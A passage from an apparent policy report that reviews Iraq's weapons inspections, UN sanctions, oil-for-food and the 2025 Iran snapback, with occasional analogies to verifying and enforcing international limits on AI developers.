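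Kamel's testimony was more favourable to Iraq than the documents were. He told UN officials in Amman on 22 August that Iraq's work on a nuclear weapon had not gone beyond studies and had stopped before the war. According to the UN's notes of the interview, which leaked in 2003, he also said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons, a claim few people repeated before the leak.

### The missing proof

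In 1992 Iraq first admitted that it had secretly destroyed weapons. It said it had hidden 85 missiles from UNSCOM the previous year and then destroyed them, more than the 48 it had given up under supervision. It had also destroyed chemical and biological weapons, and it said the records were gone too.

UNSCOM could confirm some of this by digging. Inspectors could use serial numbers on fragments to show that a particular missile no longer existed, but no number of fragments could prove that Iraq had never had others. The destruction of agents poured into the ground was even harder to confirm. The table compares what Iraq claimed about five kinds of weapon with what inspectors could establish and what people learned later. The Iraq Survey Group was the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

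| Weapon | Iraq's claim | What inspectors established | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud missiles (819) | None left | 817 accounted for by 1997 | Iraq Survey Group also found two unaccounted for |
| Mustard-filled artillery shells | About 550 lost after the war | A dozen intact shells, with agent still 94 to 97 per cent pure | Former officials disagreed over whether Iraq had kept or destroyed them |
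| R-400 bombs filled with biological agents (157) | All destroyed in 1991 | 24 confirmed by 1998 and 128 by March 2003 | UNMOVIC judged that any agent left would no longer be viable |
| VX nerve agent | 3.9 tonnes made, none put into weapons, all destroyed | Breakdown products of nerve agents, VX in particular, on warhead fragments | No stockpile found |
| Anthrax | All destroyed in 1991 | Spores at the declared dump, but no way to measure the quantity | Scientists said that they had also disposed of some near a palace in Baghdad |

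Even the starting totals were in doubt. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document listing the chemical bombs used in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from her. It indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared using, so thousands more might have been left in 1991. Iraq gave inspectors the document only after they returned in 2002.

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the Council had made Iraq responsible for disclosure and had asked inspectors only to verify. This division made practical sense because Iraq controlled the evidence. UNSCOM also believed that Iraq still had relevant documents, because Iraqi officials had often said that papers did not exist and later produced them.

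Ritter thought the standard was the problem. He distinguished between quantitative disarmament, in which inspectors account for every weapon and component, and qualitative disarmament, in which the country can no longer make or use such weapons effectively. He argued that Iraq had met the second standard by 1997, but that Resolution 687 demanded the first, which left UNSCOM trying to prove that nothing remained. He thought a few hundred old mustard shells made no military difference, because an effective chemical attack by artillery takes thousands of rounds.

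Ritter's argument is stronger on chemical weapons than on biological ones. A chemical stockpile takes hundreds of tonnes of ingredients, which are hard to hide, but a laboratory can grow large quantities of bacteria from a single vial. His argument also depended on inspectors staying in Iraq. While they were away between 1999 and 2002, Iraq developed two new missiles, the Al Samoud-2 and the Al Fatah, which exceeded the range limit in tests. Ritter turned out to be mostly right about the chemical and biological weapons, but in 2000 the Council had no way of confirming this.

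A government that ordered an AI developer to delete a trained model would face a harder version of the same problem. Copying a file leaves no physical remains to dig up, so a developer that deleted a model without witnesses might never be able to prove that no copy survived.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had little to hide after 1991 but kept acting as though it had a lot. UNMOVIC listed several possible motives without deciding which mattered most. Iraq may have wanted to save valuable equipment from destruction, protect foreign suppliers and senior officials, keep inspectors away from the leadership's security arrangements, or preserve the option of restarting its weapons programs.

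In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation for Iraq's incomplete disclosures that does not require a secret stockpile. She argues that if Iraq's leaders revealed more about past programmes, they would confirm that they had lied, which made the Council less likely to lift sanctions. If they continued to deny everything, the gaps in their account would also keep the sanctions in place. Iraq therefore made partial admissions under pressure, and each one gave inspectors another reason to doubt the next.

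Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to cooperate with the inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar on new primary sources, says that he ordered full cooperation in August 1995 but that officials went on acting as if they had something to hide. They had carried out a policy of concealment for four years, in a state where a mistake could get them killed, and could not be sure that the new order was sincere.

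The anthrax shows how this could happen. Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that they had disposed of some of it near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah in 1991. Press reports in 2005 said that they had kept this from UN inspectors because they feared Saddam's reaction. If so, inspectors could not resolve one of their most alarming questions because officials were hiding the disposal from Saddam.

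A 2006 CIA review, summarized by the analyst Paul Kerr in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, broadly agrees with her. It found that Iraq decided in 1995 to stop trying to keep banned weapons, but that its disclosures brought "added UN scrutiny and mistrust". Iraq's leaders concluded that inspections would never end the sanctions, and they put more effort into smuggling, which made outsiders more suspicious.

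Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history of Saddam's dealings with the CIA that uses captured Iraqi recordings and records, describes another misunderstanding. Saddam overestimated the CIA's abilities and assumed it already knew he had no weapons. He therefore took American accusations for a pretext and saw little point in disproving them.

Others think that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out. This may help explain why he refused to readmit them for so long after 1998. The bluffing explanation fits less well with his order to cooperate in 1995 or with Iraq's constant public denials that it had such weapons, and he may have had his own reasons for telling the FBI this. The dilemma seems to explain more of the record,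 although Saddam could have had both motives.

Some of the trouble came from the incentives the Council designed. Kerr argues that the Council promised relief for verified disarmament but could not adjust when Iraq disarmed without verification. An AI developer that had secretly exceeded an agreed limit and then stopped would face similar incentives if confessing brought penalties and a later denial brought no relief.

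### Intelligence services and the inspectors

UNSCOM could not have done its work without national intelligence services. In its first years it relied largely on governments to tell it which sites to visit. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it, and two governments shared satellite pictures, which helped reveal that Iraq was moving missile parts and destroying weapons on its own. Government representatives briefed inspection teams in Bahrain before the teams entered Iraq.

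The tips varied in quality. None of the sites that governments named as part of the biological programme belonged to it, and their lists omitted Al Hakam. Ritter describes a defector whose information about an Iraqi security service proved accurate, and who then said that Iraq had a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb. The defector claimed that about 150 Mercedes trucks carried material from the nuclear programme between depots around Baghdad, and gave their colours and number plates. UNSCOM and the IAEA investigated in 1997 and rejected the bomb claim, but the rumour persisted.

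Governments also gained information from the inspections. In early 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for about three years to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials said their help had been meant to support the inspections. Ritter says the United States and Britain used information from inspections extensively to choose targets, including presidential palaces and security sites, for their December 1998 strikes.

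Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The reports made the charge hard to dismiss, and UNSCOM could not easily defend itself because so many of its staff worked for governments. UNMOVIC later acknowledged that it had sometimes been difficult to show that staff on loan from governments answered only to UNSCOM. The Conversation counts the allegations among the reasons the Council replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999.

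UNMOVIC's founders changed the rules accordingly. They hired nearly all inspectors as UN employees and trained a reserve from more than 50 countries. Only the chairman and one office received intelligence, which passed from governments to UNMOVIC and not back. At least two laboratories would test each sample, and a portion would go to Iraq, which had disputed several of the results UNSCOM obtained from national laboratories.

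A drawback of the inspectors' independence was that governments could decide how much intelligence to share with them. Kerr notes that the United States withheld intelligence from UNMOVIC in 2003 even as its officials claimed that their intelligence contradicted the inspectors' findings. The same difficulty would arise with AI. A coalition would probably need its members' intelligence services to find a hidden data centre, and the host state would have good reason to suspect those services of collecting other secrets while they were there.

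### Sixteen weeks of inspections, 2002–03

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had previously led the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear question, carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, including 27 new ones. UNMOVIC had more than 200 people in the country by the end of February 2003.

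Iraq gave inspectors readier access to sites than to scientists. When Blix introduced UNMOVIC's quarterly report to the Council on 7 March, he said his teams had met relatively few difficulties in getting prompt access to sites. Inspectors asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private, but only 14 of them gave such interviews between January and March. Scientists could reasonably have been afraid to speak to the UN without a government witness.

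The main banned items that UNMOVIC found were missiles. UNSCOM had found the 150-kilometre range limit hard to apply, because Iraq could flight-test an unfinished missile and later increase its range by adding fuel or lightening the warhead. In 1994 it had therefore also limited the diameter of one type of missile to 600 millimetres, which inspectors could measure. The Al Samoud-2 was 760 millimetres wide, and some of its test flights had gone beyond 150 kilometres. A panel of experts concluded that it could exceed the range limit, and in February 2003 UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq had declared 97 of these missiles and had destroyed 72 by the time inspectors left.

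In February 2003 Iraq also resumed digging at the firing range where it said it had blown up its biological bombs in 1991, to recover evidence of their destruction. UNMOVIC verified the remains of 104 bombs, eight of them intact, and identified anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them (UNMOVIC 2003). These finds supported Iraq's account, although 29 of the 157 bombs were still missing.

The IAEA came closer to a firm answer. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council on 7 March that three months of inspections had produced no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The agency had concluded that the aluminium tubes American officials linked to uranium enrichment were probably meant for rockets. It had also concluded that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nuclear work was easier to rule out than biological work because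 it needs large plants and rare materials, and the IAEA had known since the mid-1990s what had happened to Iraq's plants and materials.

UNMOVIC was more cautious. Its *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), dated 28 February, described the results in terms of disarmament as "very limited so far". A week later UNMOVIC completed *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page working document. Blix and ElBaradei told the Council that the remaining work would take months. UNMOVIC carried out its last inspections on 17 March, and its international staff left the next day.

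Most of the unresolved questions concerned weapons made before 1991, and governments disagreed about what the gaps meant. The CIA stated in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Blix never claimed this. In June 2003, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that an item existed just because it was unaccounted for. He also said that the inspections and Iraq's explanations had not shortened the list of unresolved questions. Both statements were accurate, but supporters of the war paid much more attention to the list than to his warning about jumping to conclusions.

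### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group had control of the country and the power to detain and question its officials, which UN inspectors never had. Its first leader was David Kay, who had spent four days in the Baghdad car park in 1991. He resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, replaced him and delivered the main report that September.

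The group found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year, and given up hope of restarting its biological programme soon after losing Al Hakam in 1996. It also reported that Saddam had told his commanders in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, which surprised many of them, and that the regime had instructed the military to cooperate fully with the inspectors.

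The group judged that the Al Fatah missile was also banned, a question UNMOVIC had left open while it waited for information from Iraq. Iraqi forces fired more than a dozen Al Fatahs at the coalition during the invasion.

Some old chemical weapons did survive. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American and American-trained Iraqi troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs after the invasion, and that some soldiers had been hurt by them. It reported that all the weapons were made before 1991 and many were corroded. UNMOVIC had warned in 2006 that Iraq's army could have mixed up chemical and ordinary munitions, since it had marked some chemical ones as conventional. The surviving weapons were dangerous, but they were not products of the active programmes that American officials had described.

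UNMOVIC took some satisfaction in the comparison and pointed out that its assessments of Iraq's missiles had been more accurate than other estimates. The claim was fair, but the evidence for it came from an invasion that many inspectors had hoped to make unnecessary, and inspectors had also missed a biological weapons plant that they visited repeatedly.

The group credited sanctions as well as inspections with keeping Iraq from rebuilding. It judged that economic damage had convinced Saddam by the mid-1990s that he needed to get the sanctions lifted before he could think about new weapons. It concluded that he intended to pursue weapons again afterwards, but it found no written plan.

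## Sanctions: pressure, human cost and the veto on ending them

The trade embargo that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 lasted until 22 May 2003, two months after the American-led invasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* lists 39 resolutions the Council adopted on the two countries from 1992 to 2002, and none of them ended the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group later credited the embargo with helping to keep Saddam from rearming. The embargo also impoverished Iraqis who had no say in their government's weapons policy, and by 2001 some governments that had voted for it were ignoring parts of it.

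### How the embargo worked

Iraq was easier to cut off than most states because oil brought in about 95 per cent of its export earnings and left the country mainly by pipeline across Turkey and Saudi Arabia or by tanker down the Gulf. Both neighbours shut the pipelines in August 1990, and foreign warships checked cargoes at sea.

The committee that ran the embargo decided by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could block an exemption. In August and September 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil over six months to pay for food and medicine. Iraq refused, saying that UN control of the money would infringe its sovereignty. The Council made a larger offer in Resolution 986 of April 1995. Iraq agreed to the details only in May 1996, and the first shipment arrived in March 1997, more than six years after the war (Keeley, *The Sanctions on Iraq*, 2000).

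Under this oil-for-food programme, Iraq chose who bought its oil and who sold it goods. Buyers paid into a UN account at a bank in New York, and the UN paid the suppliers once its agents at the border confirmed that the goods had arrived. Until late 2000 the UN spent 53 per cent of the revenue on goods for government-held Iraq and 13 per cent on the Kurdish north, where its own agencies ran the programme. Another 30 per cent went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and the rest covered administration and weapons inspectors. At first Iraq could sell up to $2 billion of oil every six months. The Council raised this limit in 1998 and removed it in December 1999.

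Committee members could also put supply contracts on hold indefinitely. The United States and Britain placed nearly all the holds, which by Keeley's count covered about 1,000 contracts in early 2000. By spring 2002 the contracts on hold were worth more than $5 billion. The usual reason was that Iraq could use the goods for weapons. This worry was reasonable, because Iraq had passed off Al Hakam as an animal-feed plant, but it had no obvious limit. Keeley points out that a country able to make vaccines can make the main component of a biological weapon. The philosopher Joy Gordon describes in *Invisible War* (2010) how the United States held up child vaccines in early 2001 because they contained live cultures, and relented after press coverage.

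Controls on other imports were much weaker. The UN's border agents dealt only with goods Iraq had bought through the programme and had no power to stop other lorries. The Council relied on Iraq's neighbours to stop them.

### The reverse veto

The Security Council never set an end date for the embargo. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would lapse only "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had disarmed, so any permanent member could keep it in place by withholding its agreement. The Council promised regular reviews, but these changed nothing unless members agreed, and they did not cover the ban on supplying weapons materials.

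This reverse veto also let each permanent member apply its own standard. *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (Graham-Brown, 1995) quotes a study by Ian Johnstone, who observed that nothing could change until all five permanent members judged that Iraq had met the objectives "as defined by each of them". Keeley thinks the Council probably expected the embargo to be short, which would explain why China, France and the Soviet Union voted for a rule that let the United States or Britain alone keep it in force.

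By 1994 the five permanent members disagreed about the conditions for lifting sanctions. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22 and that the Council should then lift the oil ban, whatever else Iraq had failed to do. The United States and Britain opposed lifting sanctions in stages and wanted Iraq to comply with all relevant resolutions first. Some governments included Resolution 688, which demanded that Iraq stop repressing its own people. France replied that the Council had not adopted that resolution under Chapter VII and could not make sanctions depend on it. American officials said they did not believe Saddam's government could survive if it stopped the repression, so this condition was close to a demand that the government fall.

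The reverse veto had one clear success. In June 1995 UNSCOM was reporting good progress, but Iraq had not yet admitted making biological weapons. If France and Russia had been able to end the oil ban that summer, Iraq would have had little reason to open its files after Hussein Kamel defected in August. American suspicion proved justified at that moment, though some of the reasons for it had nothing to do with inspections.

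### The missing reward

Under paragraph 22, Iraq could sell oil once it disarmed, but American officials repeatedly said they would not honour that exchange. In May 1991, weeks after the ceasefire, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power, and his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, said much the same. Secretary of State Warren Christopher wrote in the New York Times in April 1994 that complying with paragraph 22 would not be enough. In March 1997 his successor, Madeleine Albright, openly disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November President Bill Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Graham-Brown attributed Washington's willingness to keep "moving the goalposts" to domestic politics and fear of what might follow in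 Iraq.

Congress then passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which Clinton signed on 31 October 1998. It made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam's government and permitted up to $97 million in military aid to his opponents, but did not authorize the use of American forces. On the same day, Iraq ended all its dealings with UNSCOM. The Act was not the cause, since Iraq had already stopped cooperating with most inspections in August. Iraq's immediate grievance was a letter the Council had sent the day before, outlining a review of its compliance. Russia, France and China had wanted the Council to promise that a good result would end the oil ban, but the United States refused.

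These statements help explain why Iraq never changed course completely, but not why it lied at the start. It submitted its first false declaration in April 1991, before Bush and Gates had spoken, when Resolution 687 still offered a fairly clear bargain. Iraqi leaders who considered confessing in 1995 or 1997 had to weigh the certainty of embarrassment against sanctions relief that one permanent member had said it would block. The 2006 CIA review, which Paul Kerr describes in his article for the Arms Control Association, found that they saw American concern about weapons as a pretext for overthrowing them.

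Washington had reasons to oppose lifting sanctions. Saddam had started two wars, and oil money would have let him rebuild. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that he did intend to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. A government that sees its opponent this way will not want to reward compliance, but it should expect little compliance beyond what inspections and threats can extract. The same would be true of a coalition that demanded that a developer stop a particular AI project while making clear that it wanted the company closed whatever the developer did.

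### The human cost

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, produced the best-known evidence of harm. In 1999 it surveyed about 24,000 households in government-held Iraq jointly with the Iraqi health ministry, and about 16,000 in the Kurdish north. Mothers' reports showed that deaths of children under five in the centre and south had risen from 56 per thousand births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. In the north the rate fell to 72. UNICEF calculated that about half a million fewer children under five would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Campaigners usually attributed all of these deaths to sanctions, but UNICEF did not, because Iraq had also gone through two wars.

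A similar estimate, of 567,000 child deaths, was already in circulation. It came from a 1995 survey in Baghdad, and Sarah Zaidi, who co-wrote the study, withdrew the estimate in 1997 after interviewing some of the families again. When a television interviewer asked Albright in 1996 about half a million dead children, she did not dispute the number and replied that "the price is worth it". She later called the answer a terrible mistake.

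Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics concluded in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 results in "an especially masterful fraud". Several large surveys after Saddam's fall asked mothers about the same years. None found a big rise in child deaths after 1990, and all gave rates far below UNICEF's.

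A working group for the UN's inquiry into oil-for-food rejected the high estimates of child mortality in 2005. John Blacker, Mohamed Ali and Gareth Jones, who had published estimates based on the 1999 survey, replied in 2007 that its results were internally consistent and that the working group had relied on weaker data. Their defence deserves some weight, because thousands of consistent birth histories would have been hard to fabricate. But the later surveys, including one from 2011, after their reply, agree with each other and show no sudden doubling of child mortality, so the doubling probably did not happen.

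The embargo still harmed Iraqis. Incomes collapsed, and the World Food Programme estimated that about 60 per cent of Iraqis depended on the government's monthly food ration. Two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Iraq, Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, resigned in protest in 1998 and 2000. Keeley cites the American sanctions scholars George Lopez and David Cortright, who thought even 200,000 deaths of all ages would be "an appalling tragedy". He also notes that Iraq's government shared the blame. It had delayed oil-for-food for years and reportedly disrupted supplies at times, and critics accused it of using food distribution for political control.

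Keeley points out that broad sanctions hurt ordinary people so that they will press their rulers to give way, but Iraqis could not press a dictator who put his own survival above theirs. The food ration may even have made families more dependent on him. When governments decided whether to continue the sanctions, they also had to rely on figures that Saddam's officials had helped to collect. The best-known figure was probably false, but it did as much as anything to turn public opinion against the embargo.

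### Kickbacks and smuggling

The UN's inquiry into the oil-for-food programme, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, published its main findings in 2005. It found that Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil through the programme and had extracted about $1.8 billion in illicit payments. Companies that sold goods to Iraq paid $1.55 billion of this in kickbacks, often disguised as fees for transport or after-sales service. The other $229 million came from surcharges on oil. More than 2,200 companies made such payments.

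Iraq could demand the money because the Council had let it choose its trading partners. The committee could have checked prices more closely, but its members were watching for weapons. UN staff flagged suspicious pricing in about 70 contracts, and Gordon reports that no member put any of them on hold over price. The United States and Britain did act against the oil surcharges in 2001, by making the committee set oil prices after the sale. This left traders little margin to pay Saddam, but it also reduced Iraq's oil exports and therefore the money for food.

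Smuggling earned Iraq far more, about $11 billion by the inquiry's estimate. Much of it was no secret. Jordan, which had no other cheap source of oil, told the committee about its purchases in 1991, and the committee merely took note. Turkey traded openly across its border, and successive American administrations waived a US law that would have cut aid to both countries. Syria reopened a pipeline from Iraq in November 2000. The United States objected, but no one stopped the flow until the invasion.

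By the inquiry's figures, roughly five-sixths of Iraq's oil income after 1991 went where the UN directed it. That is a good result for an embargo of this length, but it still left Saddam with nearly $13 billion to spend as he pleased.

### How support declined

France and Russia had commercial reasons to want the embargo lifted. By early 1995, according to Graham-Brown, both were discussing new oil fields in southern Iraq, and Iraq owed Russia large debts that it could not repay without selling oil. France resumed low-level diplomatic relations that January. In 1997, China's state oil company and a Russian group led by Lukoil signed contracts for fields they could develop only after sanctions ended. Once oil-for-food began, Iraq favoured companies from friendly countries, and Russian firms bought nearly a third of the oil.

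These governments had reasons besides money. Their reading of paragraph 22 was closer to its wording than Washington's, and their publics believed the reports of dying children. American and British companies also wanted Iraqi business, though Graham-Brown found their interest more muted. Money probably does more to explain how hard France and Russia pushed than which side they took.

Sanctions also harmed the economies of Iraq's neighbours. Twenty-one states asked the Council for help under Article 50 of the Charter, which lets governments consult it when sanctions against another state damage their economies. They received sympathy but little compensation, and tolerated smuggling became a substitute in practice. In the autumn of 2000 Russian, French and Arab aircraft began landing in Baghdad, some without waiting for the committee's approval. Jordan, Syria and Egypt expanded their trade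 with Iraq soon afterwards.

The Council tried twice to restore agreement. In Resolution 1284 of December 1999, it offered to suspend the sanctions once Iraq had cooperated with UNMOVIC for 120 days. According to the Washington Institute, the United States softened a British–Dutch draft to meet French and Russian concerns, but France, Russia and China still abstained. The suspension would lapse every 120 days unless the Council renewed it, so any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing renewal. Iraq refused the offer. Kerr suggests that the resolution may have made the path to relief even less clear.

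The new Bush administration then tried to narrow the controls. In early 2001 its secretary of state, Colin Powell, proposed letting Iraq import civilian goods freely, restricting only those on a list of items with military uses, and tightening the borders against smuggling. Russia threatened a veto in June, and Iraq's neighbours did not want stricter borders. The Council accepted the idea of a list in November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and unanimously adopted one in May 2002 in Resolution 1409, but left out the border controls. From then on, experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA had ten working days to check each contract against the list. Anything not on it went through, and an objection from one of the fifteen governments could no longer block it.

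### Did sanctions disarm Iraq?

Cortright and Lopez argued in *Containing Iraq* (Foreign Affairs, 2004) that sanctions had worked, pushing Iraq to accept inspectors and long-term monitoring and depriving its army of resources. By the American estimates they used, Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to about $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. They also thought that the 2002 reform had restored the Council's unity and that governments could have contained Saddam without a war.

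Many American officials had believed the opposite in 2002. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, made the fullest case in *The Threatening Storm* (2002), arguing that containment was falling apart and that only an invasion would keep Saddam from nuclear weapons. There was real evidence for his first claim. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam's strategy was to "outlast the containment policy of the United States", and that Iraq's arms industry budget had grown about fortyfold between 1996 and 2002. Blix told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had smuggled in 380 rocket engines.

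These claims conflict less than they seem to. By 2002 the embargo no longer kept out rocket engines, but Iraq had not used its new money to restart nuclear, chemical or biological production. The Iraq Survey Group and the CIA credited sanctions together with inspections for that, and no one can separate their effects using the record. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its weapons in 1991, when it had just lost a war, inspectors were arriving and the embargo was at its tightest. In 2000, when there were no inspectors in Iraq, Keeley doubted that sanctions alone still put much pressure on its government.

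Cortright and Lopez are right that the embargo gained time, but less convincing on how long it could have continued. Resolution 1409 was adopted ten months before the war began, Iraq's neighbours had not agreed to police their borders, and American troops were gathering in the Gulf for much of that period.

### Snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with the five permanent members and Germany. Western governments did not want Russia or China to be able to protect Iran if it cheated, and Iran did not want relief to depend on a vote that Washington could block. The Council resolved this by unanimously adopting Resolution 2231, which ended the UN sanctions but let any state in the deal bring them back by complaining of "significant non-performance". Within 30 days of a complaint, the Council had to vote on a resolution to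 keep the sanctions lifted. If it failed to pass one, the sanctions returned. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on the reference site The Procedure of the UN Security Council, reproduces the key paragraph.

Russia and China could not use a veto to stop sanctions on Iran from returning, because the Council would vote only on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, which any Western permanent member could veto. Snapback restored the reverse veto that Washington and London had held over Iraq, but only after a complaint, and Iran had sanctions relief in the meantime. The mechanism would also expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

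The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and successive Council presidents declined to act. Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they complained on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that on 19 September Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to April 2026 (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The Council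 rejected the proposal by the same split on 26 September (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned the next day.

The table compares what happened, or would have happened, under four of the Council's rules when members could not agree.

| Rule | If the Council did not agree | What one veto could do |
|---|---|---|
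| Embargo on Iraq, 1991 | Embargo continued | Keep the embargo |
| Suspension offered to Iraq, 1999 | Relief lapsed after 120 days | End the relief |
| Snapback on Iran, 2015 | Sanctions returned 30 days after a complaint | Restore the sanctions |
| Expert panel on Iran, 2025 | Mandate expired after a year | End the monitoring |

Russia and China used the last of these. They argue that snapback was invalid and that all the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which would leave nothing to monitor. The Council's old committee on Iran returned with the sanctions, but according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, it had not met once by September 2026. It had no chair, and diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026) that China and Russia had rejected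 all eight experts whom the UN proposed in April for the monitoring panel. On 17 September the two vetoed an American draft, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel's mandate for another year.

The dispute has spread beyond Iran. Gungor (2026) reports in *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council* that the Council could not agree on chairs for any of its committees in 2026, the longest such delay since the practice began in 1979. The head of the research group Security Council Report blamed mainly the quarrel over the Iran post. Backlogs built up even in committees and working groups that had nothing to do with Iran.

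Snapback removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions on Iran but not from the routine decisions needed to run them. Russia's envoy said on 10 September that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Britain's envoy said that the measures, including an arms embargo, bound every UN member. Iran's Western opponents can now freeze its assets with the Council's authority, while Russia and China, both permanent members and important trading partners of Iran, can continue to deal with it. A coalition that put automatic sanctions on an AI developer's host state would also need the monitoring body, its budget and its leadership to continue by default. Even then, the coalition could not make a major power enforce sanctions if that power considered them void.

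Western governments may move the monitoring outside the UN. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) describes one possible model, the team that governments set up after Russia vetoed the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China would have no part in it and could dismiss its reports more easily. The IAEA remains the main independent source on Iran's nuclear programme, but it withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 after the Israeli and American strikes began. According to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Council on 27 October 2026 that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant and that Iran still had not let them verify its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Russia and China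 had voted against holding the meeting, but they could not veto a procedural vote. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* summarizes a letter of 2 December in which Iran's envoy told the Council that it no longer had any legal basis for discussing the resolution.

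## Who may declare a breach: the strikes of 1993 and 1998

Sanctions on Iraq continued by default, but the use of force needed a legal basis. The Security Council had never expressly authorized force over Iraq's disarmament, yet the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq in January 1993, and the United States and Britain did so again in December 1998. Both times they relied on the Council's November 1990 authorization of force to free Kuwait.

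### The revival argument

Their reasoning, the revival argument, has five steps:

1. In Resolution 678 (1990) the Council authorized force to uphold its demands on Iraq and to restore peace and security in the area.
2. In Resolution 687 (1991) it set up a ceasefire, which suspended that authorization but did not end it.
3. The ceasefire depended on Iraq's meeting the disarmament terms in the same resolution.
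4. Iraq seriously violated those terms.
5. The suspension therefore ended, and the states that had fought Iraq could use force again.

Opponents dispute the first step over the scope of Resolution 678, which covers Resolution 660 "and all subsequent relevant resolutions". Read literally, that phrase includes the disarmament terms of 1991. *The Legal Background on the Use of Force*, a note by the law professor Frederic Kirgis for the American Society of International Law, gives the reply that the Council could only have meant resolutions it had already passed by November 1990. Zedalis, in *Dealing with the Weapons Inspections Crisis in Iraq*, adds that all of those concerned Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait in some way.

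The reply is persuasive about the phrase, but Resolution 678 also permitted force to restore peace and security. Edwin Williamson, the US State Department's legal adviser when the Council adopted both resolutions, relied on that second purpose in his answer to Kirgis. He argued that an Iraq that broke its disarmament promises was still a threat, so the purpose remained unfulfilled and states could still use force to achieve it. Taken alone, this argument would mean that the ceasefire hardly restrained the coalition, because Saddam's government would arguably have threatened the region however well it treated inspectors.

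The second step has no explicit support in Resolution 687, which never describes the authorization as merely suspended, as a group of British lawyers pointed out in a 2003 statement that appears in MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq*. They also noted that the formal ceasefire took effect when Iraq accepted the terms, not when it complied with them. Williamson thought acceptance helped his side, because Iraq had received a ceasefire in return for a promise and then broken it.

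Ruth Wedgwood, a law professor at Yale, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. According to Zedalis, she argued that because national armies and not a UN force had fought the war, the coalition's governments could decide whether to resume it. Zedalis answers that those governments had kept going back to the Council. In August 1990 they asked it for permission to stop ships, and that November for permission to fight. In April 1991 they asked for a resolution on Iraq's repression of its own people, which they would hardly have needed if the war and its aftermath had been theirs to manage.

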